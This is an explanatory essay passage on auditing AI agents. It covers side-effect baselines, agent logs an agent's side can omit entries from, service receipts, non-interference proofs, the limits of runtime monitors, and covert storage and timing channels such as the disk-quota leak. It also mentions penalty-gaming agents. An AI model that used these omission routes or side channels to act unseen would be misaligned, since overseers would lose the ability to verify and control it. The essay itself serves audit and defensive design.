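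Researchers met the same problem when they tried to train AI systems to avoid side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed measuring a system's impact by comparing the world after the system is switched on with the world as it would have been if the system had stayed off. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) then compared several *baselines*, the states against which a penalty measures change.

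The simplest baseline is the starting state, as in the auditor's snapshots. In training, it gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one of the test environments, it rewards the agent for taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before the dish reaches the end. An *inaction baseline* uses the state the world would have reached if the agent had never done anything. This removes the reason to interfere, but an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by using, at each step, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step alone.

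These researchers were designing training penalties, not audits, but the firm's auditor also has to choose a baseline. If the auditor compares the outcome with that of a firm that never installed the assistant, the unpaid $500 is an effect. If the auditor compares it with the same day but with no proposal from the assistant, the refused proposal had no effect on the supplier's money, because the clerk had already left the invoice to the assistant and the supplier would have gone unpaid either way. Both answers are correct, so a certificate that mentions "the agent's effect" has to state the baseline.

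The baseline that the auditor needs here describes a hypothetical day, so no snapshot can contain it. The auditor can estimate the baseline, for example by asking the clerk what would have happened to the invoice, or run the system a second time and compare the two runs.

### Who wrote the log?

The matching test also depends on the log being accurate. In Metere's design, the same software supplies both the list of changes and the list of approved actions, and he assumes that no attacker has taken control of that software or of the log's storage. An outside auditor may not accept this assumption.

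In most agent systems, the log comes from the *harness*, the program that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. The researchers gave records from five harnesses to human and AI readers, who could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. But none of the readers noticed more than half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records, and the two who were best at naming faults could not tell what a harness had left out. A log can therefore be very helpful for working out why an agent failed, even if its reader cannot tell whether it is complete.

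Signing the log does not solve this. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone with a separately stored copy of the latest fingerprint can detect later edits. But the chain is still valid if the harness never writes an entry or writes a false one. Zhao cites a test from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

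Zhao uses an invented case to show what an auditor can conclude. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor makes this claim checkable by narrowing it to emails sent in March with attachments, each of which needs a prior approval that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The agent's log is signed, passes every check and contains three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four.

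The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The approval server has no approval for that email, but Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. The same verdict applies to an email whose approval may have been in a server log that the firm lost while moving its storage. Calling that email a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may well have existed.

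Zhao also proves a general limit on such verdicts. Suppose two histories would leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict for both, so it can avoid error only if that verdict is "undecidable".

Now suppose that the agent, or the team running it, can leave an action out of its own log.

1. Take any history in which the claim is true.
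2. Add one email that nobody approved and that the agent's side did not log.
3. The claim is now false, but the agent's log is exactly the same.

So an auditor who uses only this log can never safely conclude that the claim is true, however well the log is signed. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that the agent's side cannot alter and that would have shown any violation.

Showing that a claim is false is much easier. A single email that clearly came from the agent and has no approval is enough, provided the log of approvals is complete. For the accounts assistant, one unexplained payment would refute the claim that the record is unchanged, while supporting that claim requires a complete list of payments from the bank. Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with the independent record in both directions, which amounts to Metere's test with an outsider supplying the list of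 changes.

The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the agent's side leaves things out but never invents them. Zhao has not yet tried the method on real records.

### Receipts from the other side

Banks already keep statements, but many services that agents use offer customers no comparable record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should issue a receipt. The service signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the services' keys, so they cannot forge receipts. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. No services had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it in May 2026, and he admits that they have little incentive to do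 so.

A lack of receipts is weak evidence that nothing happened, even though a receipt is strong evidence that something did. When the gate refuses the $500 payment, the bank never receives a request, so it has nothing to sign. The firm would find the same empty log if the assistant had sent the money through a service that does not issue receipts. Figuera accepts that an owner cannot distinguish "agent did nothing" from "agent did things off-network". He suggests that certain services could issue receipts at regular intervals, which would make missing receipts more suspicious, but he has not worked this out in detail.

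Even when the owner does find receipts, some may be missing. If the log contains twenty and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every cryptographic check. Receipts can be missed without any dishonesty, because the log's search index may not cover the relevant field, or the owner may search one log when some of the receipts are in another. Figuera suggests that the log's operator could sign a statement that the search results are complete, that owners could download and search the whole log themselves, or that services could send each receipt to several independent logs. These measures would help owners find every receipt that exists, but no receipt will exist for an action that no participating service received.

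Similarly, the bank's full list of transactions shows conclusively what left the firm's account, but it contains nothing about an account at another bank that the auditor doesn't know about.

### Evidence that something did not happen

For a single attempted payment, an auditor can sometimes do better than an empty log, because the receiving service may be able to state that the attempt is over and had no effect. *AID-Guard*, which demands such evidence before it lets an agent replace a payment that may have failed, sets out what the service has to provide:

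- an identifier tied to that exact attempt;
- a way to close the attempt permanently, so that a delayed copy of the request cannot take effect later;
- a reliable answer to whether the payment went through or was closed without effect;
- storage of that answer for as long as the system might need it.

The designers tried this with the test version of Stripe, a payments company. In 30 trials, they cancelled a payment that Stripe had already created but not completed. Stripe reported that it had received no money, rejected a later attempt to confirm the payment, and processed exactly one replacement. In another 30 trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials do not show how the system behaves when the confirmation takes effect first.

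This is good evidence about a payment that reached Stripe and then stalled. It does not help much with the firm's refused $500, because the bank never received an attempt that it could close.

The evidence may also be out of date. *AID-Guard* can detect altered or missing items within the records it receives. But the central store could omit its most recent entries and return an older, internally consistent version. Detecting this requires an outside witness, which the prototype does not have.

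Ordinary research data also has gaps in the evidence. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues collected 1,809 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each of which would have sent something out or made a lasting change. For 17 of them (less than 1%), the record did not preserve enough evidence of the state afterwards to verify what the action would do to a file. Fourteen of the 17 advanced an attack, so the evidence was missing for about 2.4% of the attack-advancing actions and 0.2% of the rest.

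These numbers are small, and the difference may be specific to this set of attacks. But an auditor who treated missing evidence as "no effect" would have made most of those errors on harmful actions. Liu and colleagues could exclude the 17 cases under a rule they had fixed before scoring, but an auditor certifying a particular run cannot exclude an action because evidence is missing, and would have to report its effect as unknown.

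## What does non-interference require, and can one run establish it?

An auditor with a complete record of a run would still know only what happened during that run, but non-interference also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the term in 1982 in *Security Policies and Security Models*, and it became a standard way to describe computers that hold military secrets. On such a computer, nothing that users with high clearances do may change what users with low clearances see. The same definition can describe an agent whose actions should not affect the people outside.

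### Deleting the agent's commands

Goguen and Meseguer model a computer as a machine with states. Users give it commands, which can change its state, and each user sees some output. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*, one group of users does not interfere with another if, for any sequence of commands, deleting all the first group's commands does not change what the second group sees.

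For the firm, the machine consists of the gate, the payment tool, the accounts and the logs. The first group is the accounts assistant, whose commands are the actions it proposes. The second group is everyone outside, including the clerk, the supplier and the auditor.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition as an equation. In slightly simplified notation:

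*output(α, b) = output(purge(α), b)*

- *α* is any sequence of commands, from anybody.
- *purge(α)* is the same sequence without the agent's commands.
- *b* is a command that an observer gives afterwards to look at something, such as a request for an account balance.
- *output* is what the observer gets back.

The equation has to hold for every α and every b. Rushby compares b to an experiment the observer runs to try to learn about the earlier commands. If non-interference holds, no such experiment can reveal whether the agent did anything.

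Suppose that in α the clerk files an invoice and the assistant proposes a $500 payment, which the gate refuses. Then purge(α) contains only the clerk's command. The supplier finds no payment in its bank account in either case, so the two sides are equal. But another α could contain an approved $80 payment, which the supplier would see. An assistant that can pay a supplier therefore fails the definition towards that supplier, even on a day when the gate refuses everything it proposes.

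The clerk's telephone call in the earlier example shows why the second group should include everyone outside. Purging deletes the assistant's commands but keeps the clerk's. If the auditor examined only the supplier's view and treated the call as one of the clerk's commands, the supplier would hear the same call in both sequences. To find the difference, the auditor also has to check the clerk's view, which includes a refusal message in only one sequence. Alternatively, the model can treat the clerk as part of the machine.

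The model also assumes that users get information only through outputs (Purdue slides). If an observer can time the gate, the delay has to count as an output. Otherwise the equation may hold even though the observer can tell that the agent did something.

### Proving it one step at a time

The definition covers sequences of any length, so nobody can check it by trying them all. *The Generic Unwinding Theorem for CSP Noninterference Security* (Noce, 2015) explains that a practical proof needs conditions on individual actions. This method is called *unwinding*, and *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) supplied the first theorem of this kind.

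In Rushby's version, the engineer first decides which states of the machine look the same to each observer. For the supplier, two states might look the same if they agree on the contents of the supplier's own bank account. The engineer then has to show three things:

1. **Output consistency.** If two states look the same to the observer, any command from the observer produces the same output in both.
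2. **Step consistency.** If two states look the same to the observer and the same command runs in both, the resulting states also look the same.
3. **Local respect.** A command from the agent leaves the machine looking the same to the observer as it did before.

We can see why these conditions are enough by comparing two copies of the machine that start in the same state, one running α and the other running purge(α). When a command in α comes from somebody other than the agent, both copies run it, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to the observer. When it comes from the agent, only the first copy runs it, and local respect keeps them looking the same. At the end, output consistency guarantees that the observer gets the same output from both.

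This proof covers every command the agent could give, so an engineer could prove non-interference without being able to predict which commands the language model will choose. The difficult part is the rest of the system, where the engineer has to show that no kind of proposal, whether the gate allows or refuses it, changes anything the observer can see.

Rushby also proves a converse, that for any machine that satisfies non-interference, some choice of which states look the same satisfies all three conditions. But an engineer may not find that choice. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, describes this as the practical problem with unwinding, since a poor choice produces reports of leaks that do not exist.

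### The disk quota

A system can obey an access rule and still leak information, as Jonathan Millen learned at a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation. A team there was designing a secure kernel, the core of an operating system, for the PDP-11/45 computer. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the *Bell–LaPadula model*, under which a program may not read data above its own security level or write data below it. Then the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level program could still signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota.

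In a simplified version of the case, two programs share a disk quota, and the low-level program tries to create a file. The table compares a run in which the high-level program is active with a run without its commands.

| | High-level program active | Its commands deleted |
|---|---|---|
| High-level program | Fills the remaining space with its own files | Does nothing |
| Low-level program | Asks to create a file | Asks to create a file |
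| What the low-level program sees | An error, because no space is left | A new file |

Both runs obey the Bell–LaPadula rules. The high-level program writes only to its own level, and the low-level program never opens a high-level file. Yet the answer the low-level program gets depends on what the high-level program did, so the machine violates non-interference. Each attempt to create a file can pass one bit to the low-level program.

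Rushby explains how a correct proof can miss this. The Bell–LaPadula model restricts access to the objects it lists, such as files. The list omits internal data that the security mechanism needs to work, including the count of remaining disk space in this example, so the model doesn't restrict information that flows through that data.

Unwinding exposes the problem however the engineer defines what the low-level program can see. If the engineer treats a full disk and a disk with free space as looking the same to that program, output consistency fails, because the same request returns an error in one state and creates a file in the other. If the engineer treats them as looking different, local respect fails, because the high-level program can change one into the other.

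A firm with an action gate could have the same problem without any disk. If refused requests count toward the payment service's hourly limit, and the firm's payroll program shares that limit, a refused $500 payment might cause a payroll request to fail.

### One run cannot settle it

Suppose an auditor watched only the run in which the low-level program got an error. A different machine that gives the low-level program no disk allowance could produce the same run, because the program would get the error whatever the high-level program did. That machine satisfies non-interference towards the low-level program and the shared-quota machine does not, so the auditor cannot tell from this run alone whether the machine that produced it satisfies non-interference.

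*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of this difference. A *trace* is the record of one run. An auditor can check many security rules, such as "No payment above $100", one trace at a time, and the system complies if every trace does. But under non-interference, whether a trace is acceptable depends on what happens in another trace, the one without the agent's commands. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also classes information flow among the requirements that nobody can judge from individual runs.

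The usual way of classifying rules about single runs distinguishes *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which state that something good eventually happens. John McLean had already proved in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) that several related security properties fall outside this classification. These "possibilistic" properties concern what an observer could consider possible.

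This also means that removing behaviour from a system can make it less secure. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing the first two choices leaves only runs that were already possible, but the program now reveals the secret every time. Making a gate stricter can therefore cause a system to violate some versions of non-interference, though it can never cause a violation of a rule like "no payment above $100".

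### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider had examined the consequences for monitors in 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers programs that watch another program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These include reference monitors and firewalls. Such a monitor sees what has happened so far, but has no information about later steps or about other runs that might have occurred. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce a rule only under these conditions:

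- The rule judges each run by itself.
- Once part of a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Non-interference fails the first condition, so no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule.

An action gate usually refuses an action and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors stop the program. Schneider addresses this difference, arguing that giving a monitor the option of notifying the program does not increase the set of rules it can enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, refine Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Schneider gives the passage of time as an example of something no monitor can stop, and a gate cannot stop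 it while a reviewer considers a proposal.

Schneider points out in a footnote that a monitor may still be able to enforce a stricter safety rule that guarantees non-interference. One of his examples of an enforceable rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. If messages are the program's only way to communicate, nobody can learn the file's contents from it. But the rule also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

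Rushby provides a stricter rule for systems that list which data each program can change and which it can observe. Non-interference holds if the system enforces these lists and the agent can't change anything the observer can see, either directly or through other programs. The lists have to include the system's own counters and logs. If the MITRE kernel's lists had included the disk quota, they would have shown that the high-level program could change it and the low-level program could observe it.

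A gate's designer can use this to prove non-interference, but requiring non-interference towards everyone outside would rule out visible refusals as well as payments and messages.

### Running the program more than once

*Secure multi-execution* enforces non-interference by running one copy of a program for each security level. Each copy may produce output only at its own level and receives blank values in place of any higher-level input. Devriese and Piessens introduced the technique in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010).

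In their example, a script on a webmail page copies the text of a user's email into a request to an outside website. The email is classed as secret and the request as public. Under secure multi-execution, the public copy of the script sends the request but gets a blank in place of the email. The secret copy can read the email, but the system suppresses its request, so the website receives only the public copy's request, which contains nothing from the email.

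Devriese and Piessens proved, for a small, deterministic programming language, that the technique makes any program non-interfering. They also proved that it leaves the inputs and outputs of an already non-interfering program unchanged, provided the program's ordinary run finishes. They say no combination of analysing the code in advance and monitoring it as it runs could achieve both. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), a later work on information-flow control, explains the advantage by noting that exact detection of violations is impossible, so its method and similar ones change what the program does instead of trying to decide whether it is safe.

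The computer has to run one copy of the program for each security level. Running the copies one after another multiplies the running time by roughly the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. In tests with a web browser's JavaScript engine, some programs ran faster than usual because one copy could continue while another was waiting for data.

The guarantee also depends on how the proof measures time. In *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf distinguish between proofs that count program steps and proofs that cover time on a real clock. Two branches of a program can have the same number of steps but take different amounts of time, for example because one finds its data in fast memory. Most of the formal definitions the paper reviews count steps, while the published attacks it cites used real time.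 The paper also identifies a mistake in one of Devriese and Piessens's formal claims, but shows that one of the original strategies gives a stronger guarantee than its designers had proved.

Secure multi-execution is also of limited use to the firm's auditor because it gives a system non-interference without showing whether the system had it before. At the firm, everything the supplier sees would come from a copy of the system in which the assistant's proposals are blank. The refused $500 payment would not affect the supplier, but the supplier would never receive an approved $80 payment either. The technique also works only on software, which can be run more than once, so it can't cover the clerk.

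### Testing with and without the agent

An auditor can still run the firm's system once with the assistant and once without it, and compare what an observer sees. Suppose the system is deterministic, meaning the same commands always produce the same outputs, and everyone else gives the same commands both times. Then any difference in what the observer sees refutes non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a violation of this version of non-interference as a pair of finite runs, like the two columns in the disk quota table.

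A matching pair proves much less. Suppose the shared disk has 1,000 free blocks, and the high-level program uses 900 of them in every test. The low-level program will always be able to create a small file, so every comparison will match. The leak appears only when the high-level program uses the last 100 blocks. More tests would expose it if one of them filled the disk, but no finite number of tests covers every sequence of commands.

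Clarkson and Schneider show how to turn the comparison into a proof for properties that can be refuted by comparing two runs. An engineer treats two copies of the system as one larger system and states a safety property of the combined system, such as "the low-level program gets the same answer in both copies". Standard methods for proving safety properties can then cover all possible pairs of runs, including untested ones.

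If only the agent behaves randomly, it may make different proposals in each run, so the auditor cannot be sure which cases the tests covered. The definition does not change, because it already covers every sequence the agent could propose. If the machine is also random, for example because the gate uses a language model as a judge, the same commands can produce different outputs. Two runs may then differ even if the agent had no effect, so one mismatch no longer refutes the claim.

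For random systems, Clarkson and Schneider define *probabilistic non-interference*, which requires the probability of each thing the observer might see to stay the same whatever the secret inputs are. To check this, the auditor would need to compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the agent, and could easily miss rare effects. If the assistant changes what the supplier sees in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that 300 independent test runs will contain no such change (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

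Some definitions for unpredictable systems are much weaker, requiring only that the same observations remain *possible*. If a supplier's invoice were late 99% of the time with the assistant and 1% of the time without it, the system could still pass, because the invoice can be late or on time in both cases. Clarkson and Schneider prove that no finite set of runs can show that a system violates a definition of this type, because an outcome that hasn't appeared in the tests without the agent might appear in the next one.

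### Exceptions for refusals and logs

A gate that records or reports its refusals violates the strict definition. In the earlier comparison of observers, the security officer found a log entry and the clerk found a message, but only if the assistant had proposed the payment. Purging the proposal therefore changes what each of them sees.

The firm could avoid this by having the gate refuse actions silently and keep no readable record, but it would then lose its evidence that the actions were not executed. Such evidence has to be visible to someone, so a firm that wants it needs a definition of non-interference that makes an exception for refusals.

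One kind of exception allows information to pass only through a chosen intermediary. Rushby illustrates this with a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The device sends the body of each message through an encryption unit, while the address takes a separate route because the network has to read it. Incoming messages must have some effect on the network side, but only through these two routes. The ordinary definition can't express this, because it can only forbid the incoming side from affecting the network side at all or allow every effect.

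*Intransitive non-interference* can express it. Under an intransitive policy, A may affect B and B may affect C, but A is not allowed to affect C directly. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at a definition was wrong, and Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory one. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably false or of little use, and published a different theorem with a computer-checked proof.

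Under the new definition, the purge keeps an agent's command if a chain of permitted effects connects it to the observer through later commands. Suppose the firm's policy allows the assistant to affect the gate, and the gate to affect the security officer, but doesn't allow the assistant to affect the officer directly.

- The assistant proposes a payment, the gate writes a log entry, and the officer reads it. The purge keeps the proposal because the gate acted after it. The two sequences are identical, so the log entry does not violate the policy.
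- The assistant writes to the officer's log without any action by the gate. The purge deletes the assistant's command, the officer sees a difference, and the system violates the policy.

The second case shows that the exception still limits which routes the assistant can use to reach the officer. But the policy doesn't restrict what passes through the gate. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. A gate that copied the assistant's entire message into the log, including a customer's medical details, could satisfy the same policy as one that wrote only "refused".

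*Declassification* can restrict the content as well. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives the example of a login page, which has to reveal something about the secret password because it accepts the correct one and rejects all others. The exception allows the program to reveal only the result of the comparison. Similarly, the firm could allow its log to show that the gate refused a payment without including the assistant's own text. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extended the method of running several copies to handle such exceptions.

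An exception also has to be safe from manipulation. In another of Shmatikov's examples, Alice's program releases her data once a variable shows that she has received $10. Anyone who can change that variable can get the data without paying, so Alice must be able to trust its contents. This requirement, called *robust declassification*, is hard to meet for a log of refusals. Even if each entry contains only the word "refused", the assistant influences when an entry appears, because the gate writes one only after the assistant proposes something.

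## How can a confined program still affect what others see?

A program can pass on information through many indirect paths, such as the timing of a log entry. Computer scientists have studied such paths since Lampson asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), how to keep a program from passing information to anyone except its caller.

Lampson imagines a *customer* who gives confidential data to a *service*, a program that belongs to somebody else. The operating system can stop the service from opening the customer's other files, but the service needs the data it was given and may pass it to its owner. The customer could detect bad work from the wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

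A confined program can't leak, whatever its code tries to do. Lampson doesn't require the program to still work under confinement, and accepts that it may get stuck if it tries to escape.

In the running example, the firm is the customer and the accounts assistant is the service. Lampson is concerned with who learns the customer's data, whereas the auditor wants to know whether the assistant affected anyone. But the assistant can pass information to an observer only by changing something the observer sees, so every leak is also an effect. An effect need not be a leak, because a refusal might slow down another program, and so violate non-interference, without telling anyone anything useful.

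### Seven ways to leak

Lampson lists seven leaks and sorts the paths they use into three classes. *Storage channels* use data the operating system keeps, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read. *Legitimate channels*, also called permitted channels, are outputs the service is meant to have. *Covert channels*, in Lampson's sense, are paths that nobody intended to carry information.

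| How the service passes on the data | Lampson's class |
|---|---|
| Remembers it until the owner next calls the service | Storage |
| Writes it to a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage |
| Writes it to a temporary file and gives the owner access | Storage |
| Sends a message to one of the owner's programs | Storage |
| Encodes it in the bill, or in its use of resources that the owner pays for | Legitimate |
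| Uses the locks that prevent programs from reading and writing a file at the same time | Storage |
| Varies how heavily it loads the computer | Covert |

The customer can't block the bill, because the owner needs a copy. A strict format for bills would reduce the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. The lock is harder to spot because the service needs only permission to read a file. Other programs can tell that the file is in use when their own requests to open it fail. In the last case, other programs detect that the computer has slowed down. This signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

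### What confinement would demand of a gate

Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no information between the calls made to it. The simplest rule that then guarantees confinement is *total isolation*, which forbids the program to call any other program. This covers every transfer of control the program causes, even when the operating system steps in to fetch data from a disk. Lampson considers the rule quite impractical. An agent under total isolation would have no tools and could not send proposals to the gate, so the gate would have nothing to refuse.

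A less strict rule, *transitivity*, lets a confined program call other programs only if each is either trusted not to leak or also confined. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. An action gate is similar because it receives every proposal and also communicates with tools, logs and reviewers. The firm would have to trust the gate, and trust or confine every tool the gate lets the assistant use.

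The tools are hard to confine if the gate can't monitor what they do after it approves a request. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can monitor and which effects it can block.

These rules don't cover the bill or the load on the computer. For those, Lampson proposes *masking*, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers would then write their own bills, much as companies already do with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can reject the order.

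Masking needs *enforcement*, which means the operating system must make sure that the program's effect on covert channels matches what the caller specified. This may require slowing the program down or performing otherwise unnecessary disk operations. Lampson calls enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but says it could add a lot of overhead, and suggests limiting a channel's capacity as an alternative with less overhead.

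For a gate, masking would require the firm to decide everything that outsiders can observe about a proposal, including what a refusal notice contains and when it appears. Enforcement would require the gate and the computers it runs on to follow those decisions whatever the assistant proposed. A gate fails this standard if it passes on the assistant's own explanation of a refusal or responds sooner to some proposals than to others.

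Masking also assumes that the caller knows what the output should be. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who can't see how the service calculates a bill, and so can't write the bill or check anything beyond whether the total is plausible. Similarly, the firm's clerk can tell whether a free-text explanation from the assistant makes sense, but not whether a different one would have been just as good.

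### Time is harder to control than storage

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he argued that the Bell–LaPadula access rule, which forbids writing data to a lower security level, could close storage channels if it covered every object that can hold information. He thought identifying all these objects was difficult but possible. The disk-quota leak shows why the list must be complete.

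Access rules don't stop a program from learning something from how long an operation takes. Lipner considered giving each program a *virtual time* that depends only on its own activity, so that other programs could not affect its clock. But people can also tell time without the computer. The clerk at the firm, for instance, can look at a wall clock while waiting for the gate.

Lipner concluded that closing these channels would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, 2009, *Confinement*). Closing them might even be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

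The second rule Lipner mentioned for closing storage channels, the *high-water mark*, can itself create one. It gives every new object the highest classification of anything its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) pointed out in an informal working paper, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, that if less privileged programs can detect that new objects exist, a confined program can signal to them through the number it creates. He accepted that the Bell–LaPadula rule avoids this problem, because it appears to prohibit creating any object that such programs could detect.

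Around 1976, T. H. Van Vleck told a colleague at Honeywell that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter, according to his account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system. A few days later, the colleague demonstrated one working on a busy computer at MIT. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel, because one program can get a different result depending on what another does. Both programs in the demonstration did only what the system permitted, so an access check would not have stopped them.

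### What counts as a covert channel?

Lampson used "covert" only for the last row of the table above. As Millen explains, researchers later began to call both storage and timing channels covert. They now call a secret message inside a permitted output, such as Lampson's bill, *information hiding*. A certificate that ruled out "covert channels" would therefore rule out most of the table in today's usage but only one row in Lampson's.

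The US government's guide for people who build and evaluate secure operating systems, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), lists several competing definitions of a covert channel. Under its preferred definition, communication between two programs is covert if and only if the security policy forbids those programs to communicate. The same path can therefore be covert on one system and permitted on another.

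Many systems let users decide who may open their files but do not restrict where a program sends the contents afterwards. Gligor concludes that searching such a system for covert channels makes little sense, because a malicious program could leak the data openly. Likewise, if the accounts assistant may email anyone, the firm should restrict its email before worrying about the timing of refusals.

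Covert channels can also carry information into a program. Gligor's example is an accounts payable application that prints names on signed cheques. If someone with less authority can influence the application through a covert channel, it may print cheques it should not. The firm would want to prevent this too, but a certificate about the assistant's effects on others concerns information going out.

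The line between storage and timing channels is also uncertain. Under US evaluation criteria, a storage channel lets one program write, directly or indirectly, to a storage location that another reads. In a timing channel, one program changes the response time another observes by varying its own use of a resource. Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference. Both need something to hold the information, if only briefly, and an engineer can turn a storage channel into a timing channel by replacing the values that coordinate sender and receiver with clock readings. The guide keeps the distinction only to match the official criteria.

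The standard hard case is the *disk-arm channel*, described by Marvin Schaefer. Two programs share a disk, and the position in which one leaves the disk's arm affects the order in which the other's requests finish. The second program, the observer, relies on this order and needs no clock, according to lecture slides from UC Davis. The arm's position resembles a stored value, but the observer learns it from when requests finish. Millen recalls that John Wray described this as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and adds, "Or maybe it was a storage channel with a timing exploitation." Wray (1992) later argued that some channels have aspects of both and proposed a model of timing channels that allows for them.

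An audit may miss a channel like this one, because the person who examines stored values and the person who measures response times may each assume that the other has covered it.

### Searching by following the information

An analyst can find channels by tracing how information moves through a program or its specification. If a line of code copies *b* into *a*, information flows from *b* to *a*. If the program sets *w* to different values depending on *v*, information flows from *v* to *w*, even though the program never copies *v*. The analyst gives each variable a security level and uses a theorem prover to check that information never flows to a lower or unrelated level. Every flow that fails the check is a possible channel.

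Gligor says this method finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the specification it examines. But it also reports many that don't exist. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, the analysts couldn't prove 68 formulas, and only 14 of those corresponded to covert channels. In another case, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

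The method produces false reports partly because it considers the form of each statement and ignores the conditions under which the statement runs. In one of Gligor's examples, the analysis flags a flow through a message queue, but the code reaches that point only after security checks that prevent any illegal use. A similar analysis of the firm's software could flag a path from the assistant to the bank even if the gate always blocked that path.

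Some of the remaining flows may also be impossible to use. In one Unix-like system, the operations for reading and writing a file share an internal function. An analysis of that function finds all its flows, but some occur only during writing, so the read operation cannot trigger them. The analyst has to find a realistic sequence of operations that uses a potential channel before concluding that the channel is real.

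Millen, who worked in this field, recalls that the tools also needed formal specifications, which "no real programmer liked to write", so people used them only a few times.

### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's *shared resource matrix* was more popular, partly because analysts could apply it to informal descriptions of a system. It is a table of operations and shared attributes in which each cell shows whether the operation reads or changes the attribute.

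The table below applies the method to an example from Gligor's guide. A directory of secret files sits inside another directory with a lower security level. Only a program at the lower level can remove the inner directory, and the attempt fails if that directory still contains files.

| Operation | Program that uses it | Whether the directory exists | Whether the directory is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
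| Create a file in the directory | High-level | Reads | Changes |
| Delete a file from the directory | High-level | Reads | Changes |
| Remove the directory | Low-level | Reads and changes | Reads |

The analyst also has to add indirect reads. If an operation reads one attribute, and the system sets that attribute based on a second, the operation can also reveal something about the second.

Next, the analyst looks for columns where one program changes an attribute and another reads it. In the column for whether the directory exists, the low-level program makes the change and the high-level program can notice it. The policy allows this upward flow of information, so the analyst marks it as legal. In the column for whether the directory is empty, the high-level program makes the change and the low-level program can detect it by trying to remove the directory. The policy forbids this flow, so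 the analyst marks it as a potential channel. Kemmerer also has labels for cases where the observer learns nothing useful or the sender and receiver are the same program.

The low-level program in this example learns that the secret files exist when the system refuses to remove the directory containing them. The rule against removing non-empty directories protects the files from accidental deletion. This channel did not arise on Multics, which allowed programs to remove non-empty directories. Gligor considers it impractical to change the rule on Unix because existing programs may depend on it.

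Kemmerer's method avoids a major source of false reports because it doesn't require a security level for every internal variable. In principle it covers timing channels, although it gives no specific help in finding them. Its results depend heavily on the description the analyst starts from. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals for the Xenix operating system with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix, a version built for security. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables tested, and a third for another.

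### Can a search find every channel?

Lampson thought an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and that the designer had to list and block every one. But he doubted there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list included only the types of leak he could think of.

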